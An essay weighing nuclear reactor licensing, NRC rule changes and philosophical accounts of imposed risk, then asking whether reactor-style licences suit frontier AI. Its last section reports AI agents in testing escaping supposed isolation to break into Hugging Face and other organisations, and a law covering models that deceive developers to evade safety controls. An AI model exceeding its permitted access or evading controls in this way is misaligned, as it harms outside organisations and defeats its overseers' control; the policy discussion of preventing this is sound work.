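In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that lets companies reuse safety data from reactors tested under the Energy or Defense Department. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the agency added wording to confirm that its own standards still apply and that it will review each application independently. Reusing good test results saves money and doesn't have to weaken safety. Critics worry that some of the data will be secret and that the departments accept different levels of risk.

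The following month the NRC narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose outside experts had doubted the Lake Erie reactor in 1956. Two of that reactor's 103 fuel assemblies melted after it reached full power, although no radiation escaped. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and will no longer review licence renewals automatically. It will also lose its right to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives serious objections.

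Longstreth and colleagues think the committee should spend its time on new designs instead of familiar ones. This is sensible and would leave more time for new designs like the reactor at Lake Erie. But Davis-Besse was a familiar design that had been running for more than twenty years, and its most dangerous problem came from ageing and poor maintenance.

### Fewer staff, faster reviews

The NRC's staff fell by about 16%, from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. These figures come from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, as cited in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an article defending the changes. About nine in ten of those who left resigned or retired, and the NRC dismissed four people. Most of the officials and outsiders the auditors consulted were not worried about safety or delays.

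Commissioner Bradley Crowell was more worried. He told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 people in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). He said many of those leaving were its most experienced people, and that "interns and fellows" would replace them. The agency's proposed budget for 2027 is about 8% smaller than its 2026 budget. GAO (2026) found that the NRC had carried out none of the nine priority recommendations it had received in May 2025. The auditors still wanted it to make sure it had enough knowledgeable staff to license new kinds of reactor.

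Even so, reviews have become faster. The NRC took 14 months to approve construction of the first BWRX-300, the design the Tennessee Valley Authority has chosen for Oak Ridge, and finished four months ahead of schedule. Freedom Bunker reports that the agency once expected the same licence to take 36 months. The technical review of TerraPower's Wyoming reactor took 18 months, nine fewer than planned.

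These results show that the NRC could manage with less time than its old schedules allowed, but it is too early to tell whether reviewers missed anything, because neither reactor is running yet. Some of the improvement began before the staff left, because Congress had been pressing the agency to work faster since 2019. A smaller staff may cause more trouble in a few years, when the agency has to inspect new plants under construction while reviewing applications for more.

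### As low as reasonably achievable

The NRC sets maximum radiation doses, and for about 50 years it has also required companies to keep doses as far below those limits as reasonably practical. Engineers call the second rule ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping this rule. The limits would remain at 0.1 rem a year for members of the public and 5 rem for workers, and companies would have to take stricter precautions as workers' doses approached the limit. Operators could also ask to let some workers receive 10 rem in one year, provided they received no more than 25 rem over five years.

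The agency has long assumed that any dose carries some risk and that the risk grows in proportion to the dose. A common estimate is that each rem adds about 5 in 10,000 to a person's chance of dying from cancer. On that estimate, a worker who received 10 rem would face an extra risk of one in 200. Researchers struggle to confirm such small effects because about 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point anyway.

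Nieh compares ALARA to telling drivers to obey a 55-mile-an-hour limit and also to drive as slowly as reasonable. He says designers of new reactors cannot tell when they have done enough. Emily Caffrey, a radiation specialist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, agrees that the word "reasonable" is too vague, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that the rule, despite its faults, has brought doses down to very low levels, and that without it companies would lose a reason to keep them there.

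The NRC still assumes that every radiation dose carries some risk, which weakens its case for eliminating ALARA, the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports that the agency kept this assumption because it found "no consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative". On that assumption, a company that cheaply halved its workers' exposure would prevent some cancers. A clearer rule might set a sum worth spending for each rem avoided, as the NRC already does when it weighs safety improvements. This would remove much of the ambiguity without treating every dose below the limit as equally acceptable. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main lobby group, favours keeping ALARA at existing plants and dropping it for new ones.

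The proposal concerns everyday exposure, so it would probably have little effect on the chance of a meltdown. It would also change little for neighbours who sue, because the Third Circuit already judges operators by the dose limits and not by ALARA.

### What a weak regulator does to a licence

A reactor's neighbours cannot inspect it, so they depend on the NRC to enforce the licence. At Davis-Besse, the licence forbade the kind of leak that was corroding the reactor's lid. But the company wanted to keep selling electricity and the NRC accepted its assurances, so the condition protected no one until the plant shut down.

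A weak regulator also makes the liability cap harder to defend. The Supreme Court upheld the cap partly because it found that the cap did not loosen the NRC's licensing review. If that review becomes less demanding, the argument weakens, but victims still cannot recover more money. Operators also keep most of the legal benefits of following the rules, whether the rules are strict or lenient.

But four cases cannot show how often regulators fail. Investigators write much more about accidents than about problems caught in time, such as a crack an inspector found or a bad design a company withdrew after a difficult meeting. They also know which warning mattered, but before the accident it may have been one of hundreds, most of which came to nothing. Japan's law and institutions differ from America's, and nobody outside the Davis-Besse plant was hurt, so the cases don't support one simple account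 of how much a regulator's independence matters.

The next few years may not settle the argument about the NRC either. Suppose its recent changes doubled the chance of core damage at each of the country's 94 reactors, from the benchmark of one in 10,000 a year to one in 5,000. The chance of at least one such accident in ten years would rise from about 9% to about 17%. A decade without an accident would still be likely, and supporters of the changes would understandably take it as proof that they were right. Researchers could learn more quickly by counting near-accidents, which are more common than meltdowns, but only if the NRC has enough experienced inspectors to find them.

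## Can a state pass its legitimacy to a private company?

A state can make it permissible for a company to run a dangerous plant, but it does not give the company authority over the people who live nearby. The permission depends on the state supervising the company properly. American courts do not treat a licensed company as the state's agent, but that mainly determines who can sue whom. A company could still argue that its neighbours have no moral complaint because the public approved the risk.

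It could defend this claim in four steps:

1. A legitimate state may expose its people to some risks without each person's consent.
2. It may authorise others to expose them to such risks.
3. A licence is an authorisation of this kind.
4. A company that keeps to its licence therefore acts legitimately.

"Legitimately" here could mean with permission or with authority. Suppose the lights fail at a junction and a police officer waves a driver through. The driver has permission to cross, so he does nothing wrong by crossing, but only the officer has the authority to direct the other cars.

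On the weak reading of the conclusion, the company is like the driver, and running the plant wrongs nobody. On the strong reading, the company also gains public authority, so its neighbours should accept its decisions about the plant even when they disagree with them, as they should accept the result of a fair election. With public authority, the company could answer an objection by saying that the decision was its to make, whereas with only permission it has to show that the decision was a good one.

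### Risks nobody agreed to

Almost everyone accepts that a state may allow some risks without asking each person, but it is harder to say which ones. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts with a right not to have other people put one's health or property at risk. Taken strictly, this right would forbid anyone to drive through a town where somebody else lives. Requiring everyone's actual consent instead would produce "a society of stalemates".

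An obvious solution, ignoring very small risks, is hard to justify within a theory of rights. The American philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people who take rights seriously think it wrong to steal even a penny. If they set no minimum for harms, they have no obvious reason to set one for probabilities. Hansson replies that a small chance of a large harm need not count the same as a small harm, but he too finds nothing in theories of rights that could set the threshold.

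He therefore asks when a good enough reason can override the right, and tries out five rules.

| A person may be put at risk only if... | Hansson's verdict |
|---|---|
| the benefits are greater than the risk | Somebody else may get all the benefits |
| she gains more than she risks | This would stop nearly all traffic and technology |
| she gains more than she risks, or several people run the same risk and she gains from the arrangement | People could not exchange risks of different kinds |
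| the risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | One class could do all the dangerous work for a tiny gain |
| the risk belongs to an equitable system of this kind | His own proposal |

Risk analysts usually compare total benefits with total harms. Hansson uses the example of a gas leak at a factory to show that this ignores how risk is shared among people. The managers can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a one in 1,000 chance of dying. The release would kill ten people on average, so a manager who counted only deaths would send the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because it would be unfair to expose one man to so much danger. A company that wants to expose somebody to a risk therefore has to justify it to that person, and large benefits for the country may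 not be enough.

Hansson's rule lets people exchange risks of different kinds. A woman who lives near a reactor may drive on petrol from a refinery that endangers its neighbours, who use electricity from the reactor. Each could object to the plant next door, but all of them may be better off in a society that allows both plants. This rule is less demanding than Shrader-Frechette's position that people should have a real chance to refuse.

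A reactor could satisfy Hansson's rule if the country spread its dangerous plants around and everyone shared the benefits. This would be harder if the same district also had the refinery, the chemical works and the waste dump. Even if the reactor satisfied the rule, the liability cap might not, because after a very large accident the people who had carried the risk for everybody else would also bear most of the cost.

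Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and it leaves open, among other things, who belongs to the system and how much benefit makes up for a given danger. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that other philosophers' attempts to say which risks are compatible with people's rights have not got beyond sketches.

### Nozick on paying for risk

Nozick considered three ways society could treat an act that might harm somebody. It could forbid the act, allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone he harms, or allow it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk, harmed or not. The Price-Anderson Act takes the second approach but caps the payments.

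Paying everyone at risk would be cheap. If the risk of cancer were at the NRC's limit of 2 in a million a year, and a life were valued at the Congressional Budget Office's figure of $5 million, a company would owe each neighbour $10 a year, or $1 million a year for 100,000 people.

Nozick thought that people who received such payments could pool them to compensate those who were harmed. This would work well for common accidents. But a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people would cost the pool $5 billion, or 5,000 years of payments. The neighbours would have to find an insurer willing to take on the risk, which the companies themselves could not do in the 1950s.

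He also thought society could forbid some acts even if the person responsible always compensated the victims. People who knew that strangers might break their arms would still live in fear, even if they expected generous compensation. Many people near Three Mile Island felt this kind of fear when its owner wanted to restart the undamaged reactor, and a larger compensation fund would not have removed that fear.

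Nozick's best-known principle on this subject protects the person who wants to take the risk. If society stops an epileptic from driving because he might have a seizure at the wheel, it should compensate him for the disadvantage, for example by helping with his taxi fares. A company refused a reactor licence could not claim much under this principle, because running a reactor, unlike driving, is not an ordinary activity that people need for a normal life.

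Nozick's wider theory also counts against the company's argument. He thought a state has only the rights that individuals have given it. If no individual has a right to expose strangers to a meltdown, individuals cannot give that right to the state, and the state cannot pass it to the company. If anyone may expose strangers to a small risk provided he pays for the harm, the company already has that right and does not need to get it from the state. Either way, the company's moral position does not come from the state's legitimacy. Most people will not accept the theory as a whole, because they believe states may do some things individuals may not, such as collect taxes. But anyone who thinks the state has a special right to impose risks needs to explain where that right came from, and the usual answer is a fair vote.

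### People with no vote

A vote cannot include people who have not been born. Caesium-137, one of the main contaminants after a reactor accident, loses half its radioactivity about every 30 years. About a quarter would still remain for a child born near the plant 60 years after an accident. Used fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, even without an accident.

Later generations might still benefit by inheriting the wealth that cheap electricity helped to create and a cooler climate than coal plants would have left. If the present generation stored the waste safely and set aside money to look after it, the exchange could be fair under Hansson's rule.

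This defence does not depend on anybody's authority, because it would be just as good if a foreign government or a private charity had built the plant. A state could instead claim to act for future people as a parent acts for a child. Parents may take some risks with a child's health, such as a dangerous operation, but only for the child's sake. A government that builds reactors to lower next year's electricity bills would find it hard to claim to be acting as a trustee for people in 2200.

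Foreigners living nearby have no vote either, although a government can at least ask them.

### Acts that only the state can perform

Some philosophers deny that a state can hand over certain tasks. Suppose a judge sends a thief to prison for a month and a private company's guard locks the door. In the abstract of *The Case Against Privatization* (2012), the legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argue that the guard can comply with the state's order but cannot carry it out on the state's behalf. Punishment is meant to express the public's condemnation of a crime, and on their view a private guard cannot express it, so the thief's month in the cell is not punishment by the state.

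*What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (Volokh, 2026) reviews their later book, which develops this view. According to the book, people can act in the public's name only if they work out together what the public interest requires and stay open to direction from politicians. The book calls goods that depend on this "inherently public", and its main examples are punishment and war.

Electricity from Constellation, a private company, works as well as electricity from the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, so generating it is not much like punishment. Deciding how much danger people must live with is a better candidate for an inherently public act, but the licensing system leaves most of that decision with the NRC. If Dorfman and Harel are right, a state may let a company run a reactor but may not let it choose its own safety standard.

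Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, makes a broader objection in *The Privatized State* (2020). She argues that a government which hands too much of its work to private bodies returns its citizens to a state of nature, the condition of people without a common government. Her argument comes from Immanuel Kant, who thought people are free only if no other private person can decide alone what their rights and duties are. A properly organised democracy can decide such things in everyone's name. Cordelli objects that privatization makes people's rights depend on "the merely unilateral will of private actors", in a passage quoted in Maffettone's discussion of the book, also titled *The Privatized State*.

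According to Volokh, Cordelli sets four conditions for acting in another's name. The other person must have validly authorised the act, and the agent must do it intentionally. The agent must not act for reasons the role rules out, and must stay within the task as the other person understood it.

Cordelli thinks companies usually break the last two. Her example is WorkOpts, a firm that state governments hired to provide welfare services. Its contract required it to serve 1,200 people a year and find jobs for at least 10% of them. Its parent company also demanded an 8% profit, so its caseworkers spent much less time with each person. The firm formally met its contract, but Cordelli denies that it was acting in the government's name, because a public official would not have been entitled to cut people's help to make an 8% profit.

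A reactor manager is in a similar position when he delays an inspection to keep selling electricity. If his licence permits the delay, he may be keeping every promise the company made. But he has weighed his neighbours' safety against his shareholders' income. The public did not ask him to do that on its behalf, and a licence does not prohibit him from caring about profit.

### Could a contract make the company public?

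Volokh, a law professor who describes himself as coming from the Lockean tradition, thinks these objections prove too little. In that tradition, people have liberty before any state exists, and the state is just a tool for protecting it. If a company protects it as well as a government department does, it is hard to see what a citizen has lost.

Volokh's main reply is that a government can write whatever it wants into the contract. It could forbid profit targets, open the company's meetings to the public and keep the right to overrule any decision. He imagines starting a firm called Rent-a-Bureaucrat, which trains officials cheaply and lends them to government agencies at a profit. The officials wear the agency's uniform and obey its managers. They would meet all the philosophers' conditions while working for a private company. Cordelli would answer that a company so tightly bound is no longer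 private in the relevant sense. Volokh objects that this wins the argument by redefining "private".

He also doubts that officials act in anybody's name. If a friend studies his tastes and buys him a present, the friend is still the one who chose it. A government has a much weaker claim than the friend to act in someone's name, because it tries to follow the views of millions of people who disagree with each other. Officials can also be lazy or unkind, and citizens no more agreed to that than to the 8% profit. Another response to Cordelli, *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, also argues that policymaking by officials faces much the same difficulty as privatization.

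These are good replies to the claim that no private firm could ever do public work, but they do not help a reactor operator much. Its licence is very different from the contract Volokh imagines, because the company keeps its own purposes and chooses its own managers.

Dorfman and Harel, as quoted by Volokh, distinguish an official in an agency shielded from politics, who "holds a mandate from the polity", from a private agent, who "holds a right against the polity". The official's freedom exists only to serve the public, so the public can take it back when it stops doing so, whereas the company's freedom is partly for its own benefit. Volokh answers that the difference is an illusion. A legislature has to pass a law to rein in the agency, but to rein in the company it may only have to wait for a contract to end.

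A reactor licence can last for 40 years, so waiting for it to expire is not much of a remedy. In that time, the company is allowed to refuse any safety improvement that goes beyond adequate protection and fails the NRC's cost-benefit test, and to keep the money it would have cost. A company entitled to put its shareholders first in this way is not acting as the public's representative, though there may be good reasons to give investors this security.

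### Allowing an act and adopting it

The company's argument also assumes that a licence makes its risk-taking the public's own. Suppose a town lets a man play the trumpet in the main square. If he plays badly, people may blame the town for allowing it, but the performance is his. If the town hires him to play at its summer festival, the performance is also the town's. A reactor licence is normally like the permit. The company applies for it, and the NRC checks whether the plant is safe enough, not whether the country needs it.

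A town could advertise its square to trumpeters, without hiring any, and limit what residents with ruined hearing could claim from them. Congress did roughly this for nuclear power. It encouraged a private industry and capped what victims could recover, and it is responsible for both decisions. But Congress did not decide that a particular company should run a worn pump for another month, so the company cannot defend that choice by saying the public made it.

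Voters still bear some responsibility for a risk that their government allows. Dorfman and Harel think citizens have an extra reason to oppose injustices that officials commit, because officials act in their name. Volokh replies that citizens should oppose a serious injustice whoever commits it, so the extra reason makes little practical difference. On both views, voters have a duty to monitor the reactors their government has permitted. Permitting a reactor makes the state partly responsible for an accident, but it doesn't make the company any less responsible.

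### When keeping to the licence is not enough

A licence does not really authorise a plant if the company misled the regulator to get it, just as a patient has not really consented to an operation if the surgeon lied about how often it goes wrong. The NRC decides mostly on information from the company. If the company hides a leak or presents a guess as a measurement, the NRC gives permission for a plant that differs from the real one.

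Lying to the regulator breaks the licence, so it is not a problem for the claim that a company acts legitimately when it keeps to its licence. Silence that breaks no rule is a harder case. Suppose a company's engineers find a new way for a valve to fail. No rule covers it, nobody has a duty to report it, and fixing it would close the plant for a month. The company could keep running the plant without breaking its licence. But the NRC approved the reactor without knowing about the valve, so it never judged this danger. The company should at least tell the NRC, because otherwise it is relying on an approval that it knows to be mistaken.

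Cordelli argues that as governments hand over more work, officials lose the skills they need to supervise it, and skilled people move to the private companies. Volokh replies that he can judge his house painters' work even though he cannot paint. That is true of paint, because anyone can see the result. But a nuclear plant may run for decades without an accident whether its managers are careful or lucky, so a regulator can learn much less from good results.

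Even honest experts make mistakes, and this can matter more than the risk they calculate. Hansson points out that for an outsider, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the danger. Suppose a company calculates a one in a million chance of a disaster each year, and there is a 1% chance that its method is badly wrong and the true figure is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million:

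*(0.99 × 1 in 1,000,000) + (0.01 × 1 in 1,000) ≈ 11 in 1,000,000*

Nearly all of the danger comes from the possibility that the company's calculation is wrong. Independent supervisors are valuable mainly because they might catch the mistake. If they only repeat the company's calculation, they will repeat its error.

Profit does not by itself make a risk wrong. Surgeons earn money from dangerous operations, and most patients are glad to have them. But Hansson observes that risking somebody else's life to earn a fortune is morally different from risking one's own. A reactor's owner risks other people's lives when it saves money on safety, and the NRC relies mainly on that owner for the information it needs to prevent this. That is a good reason not to treat the company's judgement as neutral, even when its managers are sincere.

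Hansson adds that a good reason can override a person's right to be free of risk without cancelling it. A man who breaks into a mountain hut to survive a storm may have done the right thing, but he still owes the owner for the broken door. A licensed company would likewise owe its neighbours something, such as honest information and payment for any harm. It should also reduce the danger further when it can do so cheaply.

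The argument for the licensed company therefore supports the weak conclusion only if the company does not exploit gaps in the regulator's knowledge and the regulator is able and willing to act on what it learns. If either condition fails, running the reactor may become wrong before anybody revokes the licence.

### Who gains from an indemnity?

If a government indemnity commits taxpayers to pay for an accident, the company could argue that the public has accepted the risk as its own.

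A promise to cover someone's losses does not usually give them permission to be reckless. A father who guarantees his daughter's loan has a stronger claim to ask how she is using the money, because he will have to pay if she loses it. Private insurers send engineers to inspect plants for the same reason. An indemnity likewise gives the public a claim to ask how the company manages its risks, in addition to the public's interest in its own life and health.

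An indemnity makes compensation more certain, which makes it easier for the company to justify its risk to the people nearby. It is also a promise that the company may rely on, so a government that withdrew it the day after an accident would treat the company unfairly. But being entitled to the promised money does not by itself entitle the company to keep running the plant.

Large American reactors now have only a liability cap, so victims would bear any loss above it unless Congress decided to help. Like the father, they would have to cover someone else's loss, but they never agreed to guarantee anything. If paying for a risk gives a claim to control it, the people near the plant have a stronger claim than any insurer. Yet they can only ask the NRC to order a pump repaired, whereas an insurer can refuse to sell the company a policy until it makes the repair.

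### One reactor, two owners

Suppose a government runs a reactor for twenty years, then sells it to a company. The staff, equipment and inspectors stay the same, and so does the chance of an accident.

If the reactor was safe enough for the government to run, the neighbours have no new complaint about its danger. Cordelli might not object to this sale by itself. According to Volokh, she thinks individual privatizations may be acceptable until there are so many that citizens can no longer govern themselves. Dorfman and Harel also worry about the cumulative effect. In the abstract of *Against Privatization as Such* (2015), they warn that privatization can turn a political culture of shared responsibility into one of "fragmentation and sectarianism".

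The sale does change voters' power to stop the reactor. Before it, voters who feared the reactor could elect politicians to close it, without anyone having to prove that it was unsafe. Afterwards they could still have it closed, but the owner could demand compensation for losing the right to run it. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion for the early closure of their reactors.

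The profits also go to different people. If the government sold the reactor for less than it was worth, the public would bear the same risk for less benefit, which could make the exchange unfair under Hansson's rule.

The company has taken over a permissible activity from the state, but not the state's right to decide whether the country should have that activity. Voters and their representatives still have that right, though using it now costs more.

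### A safe reactor without a licence

Suppose a company secretly builds a reactor without applying for a licence. The reactor is safer than any the NRC has approved, and the company has enough money to compensate everyone harmed by an accident.

Someone who shares Nozick's view of the state would struggle to say what a company does wrong by running a safe reactor without a licence. A licence is useful evidence that a reactor is safe, as a driving test is evidence that somebody can drive, but a safe reactor is still safe without one. A follower of Kant would object that the company had no right to decide by itself what danger other people must live with, even though it happened to decide well.

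The neighbours also cannot tell this company from a careless one that makes the same claims, so they can only trust it or live in fear. If every confident company built its own reactor, some would be wrong about its safety. A company that relies on its own judgement but expects others to apply for licences is claiming a privilege it could not allow everybody.

Suppose independent engineers examine the reactor and confirm that it was safe all along. The neighbours would be relieved, but many would still be angry that nobody had asked them or their government. This suggests that licensing both checks the danger and gives the public a say in whether to accept it. The company could have the danger checked without the state, but it could not give the public that say. Even so, running a safe reactor without a licence is a much smaller wrong than running a dangerous one with every permit.

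### A licence from a captured regulator

Suppose a regulator has come to serve the companies it supervises, as Japan's had before Fukushima. It licenses a company, and the company meets every condition of the licence.

If the company helped to capture the regulator, it can hardly rely on the regulator's approval to justify the risk it imposes. Similarly, a driver who got his licence by bribing the examiner can't tell the people he injures that the state judged him fit to drive.

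The case is less clear if the company did nothing improper and believes the approval was honest. Its managers may deserve little blame, like a patient who takes the wrong pills because a doctor prescribed them. But their innocence does not justify the risk, because the people downwind never got the independent judgement that was supposed to protect them. Once the managers have good reason to doubt the regulator, their excuse weakens, and they should get an independent review of the plant and follow its advice, even if the licence requires less.

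Capture is also a matter of degree. Every regulator listens to companies and hires some of their former staff, so no licence would be valid if any influence were enough to cancel it. A better test is whether an independent regulator with the same information would have approved the plant. If so, the reactor may still be acceptable even though the licensing process was faulty. Otherwise, the licence does very little to justify the risk the company imposes. People outside the company often cannot tell which is true, which is a reason to reopen the decision under a better regulator.

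### A reactor on the border

Even a licence from an honest and competent regulator can fail to cover everyone in danger. Suppose 100,000 people live within ten miles of a reactor near a border, 60,000 in the reactor's country and 40,000 in the neighbouring one. If everyone faces the same risk, 40% of the expected deaths are abroad, but only the 60,000 can vote for the government that licensed the reactor.

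The four-step argument does not justify the company in exposing the other 40,000 to risk, because it begins with a state's right to expose its own people. A state cannot authorise a company to do what the state itself has no right to do. No domestic legal reform would fix this, however fair the vote or careful the inspectors.

The company might still justify the risk by a fair exchange. If the neighbouring country has its own reactors near the border, or buys some of the electricity, both populations may be better off if the plants are allowed. Foreign victims should then have the same claim on the compensation fund as local ones, and the two governments should agree on the terms in advance. The Espoo Convention, signed in 1991, requires governments to consult neighbouring countries about projects likely to cause them serious environmental harm. Foreigners can then raise objections but cannot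 block the project, much like the reactor's neighbours at home.

France's Cattenom plant stands about ten kilometres from Luxembourg, which has no reactors and has long wanted France to close it. In 2016 Luxembourg's prime minister offered to help pay for a different project on the site if France shut the plant. The offer may have been sensible, but it implied that France was entitled to create the danger and that Luxembourg had to pay to end it. If a French licence has no authority over people in Luxembourg, the case for France paying them while the reactors run is at least as strong as the case for Luxembourg paying to close the plant.

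## Would a reactor-style licence suit frontier AI?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. No American law requires them to get a regulator's approval before they train or release a model. A licence could require them to show in advance that their plans are safe, as a reactor licence does. But they would have to show this before training and testing as well as before release, and their evidence would be much weaker than a reactor operator's.

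### The 2023 proposals

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the NRC, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman replied, "We've been calling for this," according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing.

Altman wanted a new agency to license any work above a certain level of capability, and to take the licence away from companies that broke its safety standards. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as one for whether it could copy itself to outside computers. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) was more cautious, asking the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements". Under registration, officials may learn only that a model exists.

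Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred that existing agencies regulate particular uses of AI, such as its use in elections. Senator Mazie Hirono could not imagine a licensing scheme for such a vast technology. Altman answered that he wanted one only for future systems much more powerful than the models of 2023.

Anderljung and colleagues worked out the idea in more detail in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), distinguishing a licence to release a model widely from a licence to develop it. They thought licences would be justified only if the evidence pointed to a risk of large-scale harm and weaker rules seemed inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of that time might be excessive.

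### What the law requires now

Congress has not created the agency Altman proposed. Illinois has come closest to requiring permission. In 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic had supported, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The law's main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

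McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that from January 2027 such a company generally may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a disclosure statement on file with the state. Filing the statement does not involve a safety check of the model. The penalty for not filing is at most $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

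The company must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours. But the company writes the plan itself, so the state can punish it for breaking the plan without ever deciding how much risk is acceptable. The NRC makes that decision for reactors when it applies the standard of adequate protection.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but does not require annual audits. The European Union's AI Act covers smaller models too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a model has the abilities that create "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, but does not have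 to wait for the Commission to approve the model.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method.

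| | Must officials approve first? | Who checks from outside? | What can officials do afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor licence | Yes | The NRC | Fine the company, order a shutdown or revoke the licence |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, but the company must file a statement | An auditor the company hires, from 2028 | Fine it up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No, but the company must register | No annual audit | Fine it |
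| EU AI Act | No, but the company must notify the Commission | The Commission can evaluate the model | Fine it, or order it to restrict or withdraw the model |
| White House accord | No | An auditor working with the company | Nothing under the accord itself |

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force has told AI companies to report incidents. Companies may well obey a demand from the White House, but they did not have to meet it before starting work.

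### What would the licence cover?

An NRC operating licence covers a particular reactor at a particular site, and inspectors can compare the plant with the approved drawings. An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. A company sets the weights in a training run, which processes enormous amounts of text and other data, often for months. The company can then run thousands of copies of the model at once.

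A regulator could license the training run, but nobody knows exactly what the resulting model will be able to do. Designers can predict a reactor's heat output before construction, while developers discover many of a model's abilities by testing it after training. Licensing the finished model would avoid this problem, but the licence could soon be out of date if the model is given new tools. A model that only answers questions can do much less damage than the same model with control of a web browser and a company's email.

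The regulator could also license the company. Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed this in October, in a framework she has not yet introduced as a bill. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years, and high-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. Requiring both a charter and approval makes sense, because a careful company can still produce a dangerous model.

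Revoking a licence would also achieve less for AI than for nuclear power. When the NRC closes a reactor, inspectors can see that it has stopped, but cancelling an AI developer's licence would not delete model weights that thieves had already copied to computers abroad. A regulator would therefore have to check the company's security before it had a model worth stealing.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, could break into computer systems. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a research group that investigated, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part in the attack.

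Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that further admissions followed the Hugging Face attack, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", but no court has yet ruled on that claim.

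In November Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) noted that the incidents disclosed by leading developers had not caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion of damage, so none of them resembles a meltdown. But the model at the centre of the Hugging Face breach had not been released, so a rule that applied only from release would not have covered it. The breach also weakens IBM's case for regulating only particular uses of AI, because no customer was using the model.

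Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its system after certain incidents. The bill would apparently not have covered that breach, because it applies only to systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

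The Illinois law has a similar gap. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI might therefore not have been required to report the attack.

### Three permits instead of two

A reactor without fuel cannot melt down, so the NRC can let a company build one while the agency is still working through its hardest safety questions. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to loading fuel is giving it the means to act on real computers, which developers do during training and testing.

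A scheme that copied the two-step reactor licence would therefore need a third step between the two. Before a large training run, the company would show that it could protect the weights from theft and stop the run if something went wrong. Before connecting the model to tools or its own systems, it would show that the model could not reach anything outside them. Before release, it would present its test results and safeguards against misuse.

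Anderljung and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2023. They warned that testing and internal use make it hard to separate developing a model from deploying it, and compared such models to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may test-fly them. The comparison is good because a test flight is dangerous even if the manufacturer has not sold any planes.

Officials might find it hard to refuse a licence to a developer that had already spent $100 million on a training run. The unions raised the same worry about the Lake Erie reactor. But refusal would cost the developer less than it would cost the owner of a finished reactor, because the developer could train the model further, add safeguards or offer it to fewer customers. The regulator might therefore find it easier to refuse the developer.

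### What counts as evidence?

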